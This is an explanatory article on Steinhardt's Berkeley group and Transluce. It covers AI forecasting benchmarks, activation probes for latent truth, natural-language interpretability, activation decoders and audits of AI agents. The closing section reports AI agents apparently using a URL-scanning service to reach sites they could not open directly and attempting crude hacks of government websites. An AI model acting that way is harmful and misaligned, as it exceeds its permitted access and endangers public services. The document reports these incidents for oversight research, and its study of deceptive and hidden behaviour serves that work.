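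They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 914 test questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
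| Best language model without news search | 0.208 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined | 0.146 |

The full system closed about half the gap between the best plain model and the crowd. It trailed the crowd most on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it tended to hedge. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the two were practically tied (0.238 for the system and 0.240 for the crowd), and neither did much better than always forecasting 50%.

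Testing a model on past events is fair only if it has no access to the answers. The researchers used test questions that opened in June 2023 or later, after the models' training data supposedly ended, and restricted the search by date. Neither precaution fully prevents leaks. A news site can update an old article without changing its date, and a search engine may rank an article highly because of what happened afterwards.

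In September 2024, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting system and called it superhuman. Critics argued that its search had let in information from after the events it was predicting. Halawi tested it on a different set of questions and found that it did worse than the crowd.

### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

The cleanest way to prevent leaks is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. Metaculus does this in a regular contest between AI programs, known as bots, and its paid professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the best bots against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a draw:

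| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores use the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 50% and giving it 61%. The summer gap was only 0.26 points, and if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

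The bots fell further behind the professionals for two seasons in 2025, then almost caught up within a year. These results compare a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Four professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer contest, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, according to Wilson.

AI forecasters have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats that as a statistical tie, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time, in the summer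 season. Luck matters just as much for that win, but a year earlier the best-placed Metaculus bot had come 37th.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026, the gap had narrowed enough for the institute to publish *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity here means that there is no statistically significant difference between the two. On some questions, forecasters also see the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. An outside analysis of 527 forecasters on the benchmark found none that demonstrably beat that price. People and models may agree partly because both start from it.

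Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that they were close. He now works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the answer, but the Metaculus results support his new view.

Three co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched a forecasting start-up called Epochal on 24 November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026). Epochal's first product gives AI agents an archive of nearly thirty years of the web, so that they can practise predicting past events without seeing how they turned out. Autocast's dated news collection had the same purpose on a smaller scale.

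Most of the questions in these contests close within months and have a clear answer, like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A government deciding how to regulate AI would more often want to know what will happen if it passes a certain law. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls predictions of this kind conditional forecasts and lists them among the things researchers have yet to test properly. They are hard to score because only one choice gets made, and nobody sees what the others would have led to.

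## Experiments on language models, and AI systems that study other AI systems

In 2021 Steinhardt told Imbue that he expected to keep collecting "phenomena" after he stopped collecting data sets. By a phenomenon he meant a pattern in how models behave, such as adversarial examples, which researchers found by querying models in a new way rather than by gathering new data. He also said that a data set can flop because its makers are "hostage to a community" that may not care to compete on it, whereas an experiment on a phenomenon is worthwhile as long as the experimenter learns something.

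Steinhardt was already considering deception as a subject to study. In December 2022 the group published an experiment on a closely related problem. A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer.

### Looking for truth in the activations

A model that learns to imitate human writing will repeat common human mistakes, and a model that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. More human feedback doesn't help with questions that people can't judge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns of Berkeley, Haotian Ye of Peking University and colleagues therefore looked for the answers in a model's activations, without giving their method any correct answers to learn from. Burns and Ye led the work equally.

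The researchers wrote out a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations. The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove most of the difference caused by the last word, the researchers took the average activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracted them from the activations of each "Yes" version. They did the same for the "No" versions.

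They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that a statement is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 for both versions gives 1.45.

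Across five models and ten data sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and corrected for any bias towards one answer. They left a sixth model out of the average because its training data included most of the data sets. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that the unsupervised method missed.

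The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same, as they had hoped. But most of the models they tried weren't misled, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would fit the pattern they were training for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that splits the questions into two groups fits it perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" on questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse on the rest. The two probabilities for each question sum to one, and neither falls between 0 and 1, so the probe's loss is zero.

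The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested whether it would by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, or chance level, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's, though the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies.

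The 71.2% accuracy still holds for ordinary prompts, where the right answer may well be the most prominent difference between the two versions. But Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions whose answers people can't check, and on those nobody could tell whether a probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion.

### Explanations in words, and ways to check them

A probe produces only a number, while other interpretability methods produce diagrams of a model's parts. One example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which Steinhardt co-wrote with Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The paper traced how GPT-2 small identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Ruiqi Zhong, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted explanations in plain language.

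In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues built a system that takes two large collections of text and describes how they differ. A person might have to read hundreds of examples to see the pattern. Many questions about models can be framed as comparisons of this kind. Researchers can compare texts that activate a neuron with texts that don't to find out what it responds to, or compare training data with test data to describe a distribution shift.

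The system has one model propose descriptions and another check them. GPT-3 could take in only five texts from each collection at a time, and a pattern in ten texts can easily be a coincidence. The researchers therefore collected 60 proposals based on different samples. A second model, UnifiedQA, then tested each proposal on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. For the proposal "is more positive", UnifiedQA judged whether the first text in each pair was more positive than the second. The system kept the five proposals that UnifiedQA judged true most often. Zhong and colleagues had trained both models for these jobs, using 302 descriptions and example texts that GPT-3 wrote and people checked.

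They tried it on 54 pairs of collections for which people had already written descriptions:

| System | At least one of five descriptions close to a human one |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, without training or checking | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, with both | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, with both | 76% |

The test was fairly generous because it allowed the system five attempts, although the researchers rated the descriptions without knowing which system had produced them. In some cases the system described the data better than the people using it had. Several recent papers had used a collection called SUBJ to test whether models can recognise subjective writing. The system described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, which are the two kinds of text its creators had used to make it.

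The check shows that another model judges the description to fit the data. A description can pass because it correlates with the real difference. For instance, "people need shelter" will often be true of texts about earthquakes.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used a stricter check, in which a description had to predict new failures. They studied CLIP, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Many image generators at the time worked from those numbers, so if two sentences with different meanings had nearly the same numbers, the generator could not draw both correctly. Their system, MultiMon, works as follows:

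1. Search a large set of captions for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically but another language model treats as different.
2. Show GPT-4 150 of these pairs and ask what general kinds of mistake they have in common.
3. Ask GPT-4 to write new pairs that should cause each kind of mistake.
4. Measure whether CLIP confuses the new pairs too.

GPT-4 came up with 14 kinds of mistake. One was ignoring quantities, so that CLIP barely distinguishes "a table with a few cups" from "a table with many cups". For 12 of the 14, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about CLIP's weaknesses without showing it any pairs, it named only two of the 14, which suggests that most of its answers didn't come from descriptions of CLIP in its training data.

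Two of the researchers then looked at images from four generators, without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% for a version of the system that started from random captions. DALL-E 3, which came out after the first version of the paper and used a different text model, also made many of the same mistakes. It failed on 69.3% of the prompts they tried, though they tried only 27. All these generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

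### Asking questions about activations

Zhong's and Tong's systems explain a model from its inputs and outputs. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, called a decoder, to explain another model's activations directly. The decoder receives the activations and a question in ordinary English, then writes an answer. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026.

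Nobody has a large stock of activations labeled with correct explanations, so Pan and colleagues made their own training data. A commercial language model wrote instructions for an assistant, such as to adopt a formal manner, along with questions and answers about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". The researchers ran conversations with these instructions through the model they wanted to study, the target, and saved its activations. They then trained a copy of the target, the decoder, on 16,732 examples to answer the questions from the saved activations. In some examples, the activations came only from the conversation, not the instruction, so the decoder had to infer the instruction from its effects.

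The trained decoder could describe a persona that a hidden instruction had given the target, and recover facts about people and things the target had just read about. Pan and colleagues warned that the decoder could also make things up.

Such answers are hard to check, because a decoder is itself a language model that has learned facts of its own. If the target has just processed the words "United States" and someone asks the decoder about the currency, the decoder may recover those two words from the activations and get "dollar" from its own training. The answer would then not show whether the target contains any information about the currency.

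Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained a decoder on Pan's data and gave it six kinds of factual question that earlier researchers had used. It got 64% right, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, an earlier method that puts activations into a model without extra training. But an ordinary copy of the model that received only the original text also got 64%. These questions therefore can't show that a decoder extracts anything beyond the prompt.

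Li and colleagues next taught target models facts about invented people, which the decoder had never seen. When each person's nationality matched what their name suggested, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, it answered no questions correctly.

They also tried the reverse, teaching invented facts to the decoder but not to the target. A decoder that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero. The actual decoder averaged about 27% across the six attributes, no worse than the 24% it got when the target had learned the facts too. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of both figures, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

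Decoders can do better than this with broader training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of task to Pan's data, for a total of about a million examples. In one, the decoder answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the other it predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The team included researchers from Truthful AI and Anthropic but nobody from Berkeley.

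One of their tests used 20 models, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, so a decoder could not find it by reconstructing the text. Their decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tasks, their decoder did at least as well as every other method tested, including methods that only involve asking the model questions. Even decoders trained only on Pan's data had some success on these tasks, so Li's scores of zero don't show that such decoders ignore the activations.

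A decoder that is right 21% of the time can still usefully suggest what to investigate, provided someone checks the suggestion another way, because its wrong answers read as well as its right ones. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to run LatentQA from its released code and trained model, although Li and colleagues did train a decoder with the same method. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists how well the decoder generalises as an unsolved problem.

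### Transluce

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, an interpretability researcher, launched Transluce in October 2024 to build AI systems that analyse other AI systems. In its founding letter, they argued that the public can't properly oversee AI unless outsiders can use and test the tools for auditing it. They planned to release their own tools as open source and try them first on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. Once other people had vetted the tools, Steinhardt and Schwettmann would take them to AI companies and governments.

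Transluce is separate from the Berkeley group and has a more practical purpose. A university group exists partly to train doctoral students, who need papers and a thesis. Transluce employs engineers and scientists to build products such as Docent, which analyses records of what AI agents did. According to Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, previously worked on AI policy in the White House, Congress and the Department of Defense. Its advisers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Percy Liang, Steinhardt's former supervisor. Transluce raises money from donors, while the Berkeley group's known grants pay mostly for computing and students.

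An auditor also has to worry about its independence more than a university group does. In April 2025 Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Outsiders can normally test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, so an evaluator that depends on this access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Transluce has published an independence and transparency policy, which readers can compare with how it conducts particular evaluations.

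Much of Transluce's research continues work the Berkeley group started. Zhong had suggested using his method to describe what makes a neuron respond, and one of Transluce's first reports was about automatically explaining neurons at scale. In November 2025 it published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers had stopped using them as units of explanation and trained additional networks to find cleaner units. Transluce found that about 100 neurons were enough to steer a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. That is few enough for people to inspect, out of the hundreds of thousands a language model typically has. Verb agreement is a narrow skill, though, and a long chain of reasoning may involve far more of the network.

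Transluce has also started working on decoder models. It says it aims to train "Oversight Foundation Models" that are better than people at answering questions about how other models behave. Its *Research* page lists a November 2025 report on extracting what a model represents about its user, *Predictive Concept Decoders* from December 2025, and *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* from August 2026. A trillion parameters is more than ten times the size of the largest open-weight model in Karvonen's experiments, which had 70 billion. Li's objection is stronger at this size, because a larger decoder stores more knowledge and can produce more convincing guesses.

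### Agents on public websites

In September 2026 Transluce published two reports on AI agents that other people were running. The evidence came from public records of web activity, including those of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and records each scan.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents seem to have used the service to reach parts of the internet they couldn't open directly. Three times, they tried to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The researchers came from Transluce (including Steinhardt), MIT and two companies.

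A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues also reported two crude hacking attempts by AI agents, one on a US Department of Education site and the other on Library and Archives Canada. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the Education Department site received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, and the department found no effect on its services.

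Records like these seldom show who was responsible. Cable and colleagues linked some of the urlquery activity to groups of agents that earlier investigators had attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts on the US and Canadian sites to OpenAI. The data those agents tried to get from the Education Department seemed to match a question about school counsellors and bullying in a Google benchmark, which suggests what the agents were doing but doesn't establish whose they were. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists the model and operator as unknown for an October case in which agents apparently searched historical newspapers.

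The reports can't show how common such behaviour is either, because they include only agents that used one of two services, urlquery or a Portuguese web archive. A request log also leaves out the agents' instructions and reasoning, so the researchers could not tell why the agents sent a series of odd values for the state they were asking about in the 40 seconds before the attempt on the Education Department site. The log also doesn't show whether a person told the agents to try hacking the site or they tried it on their own while looking for school statistics.
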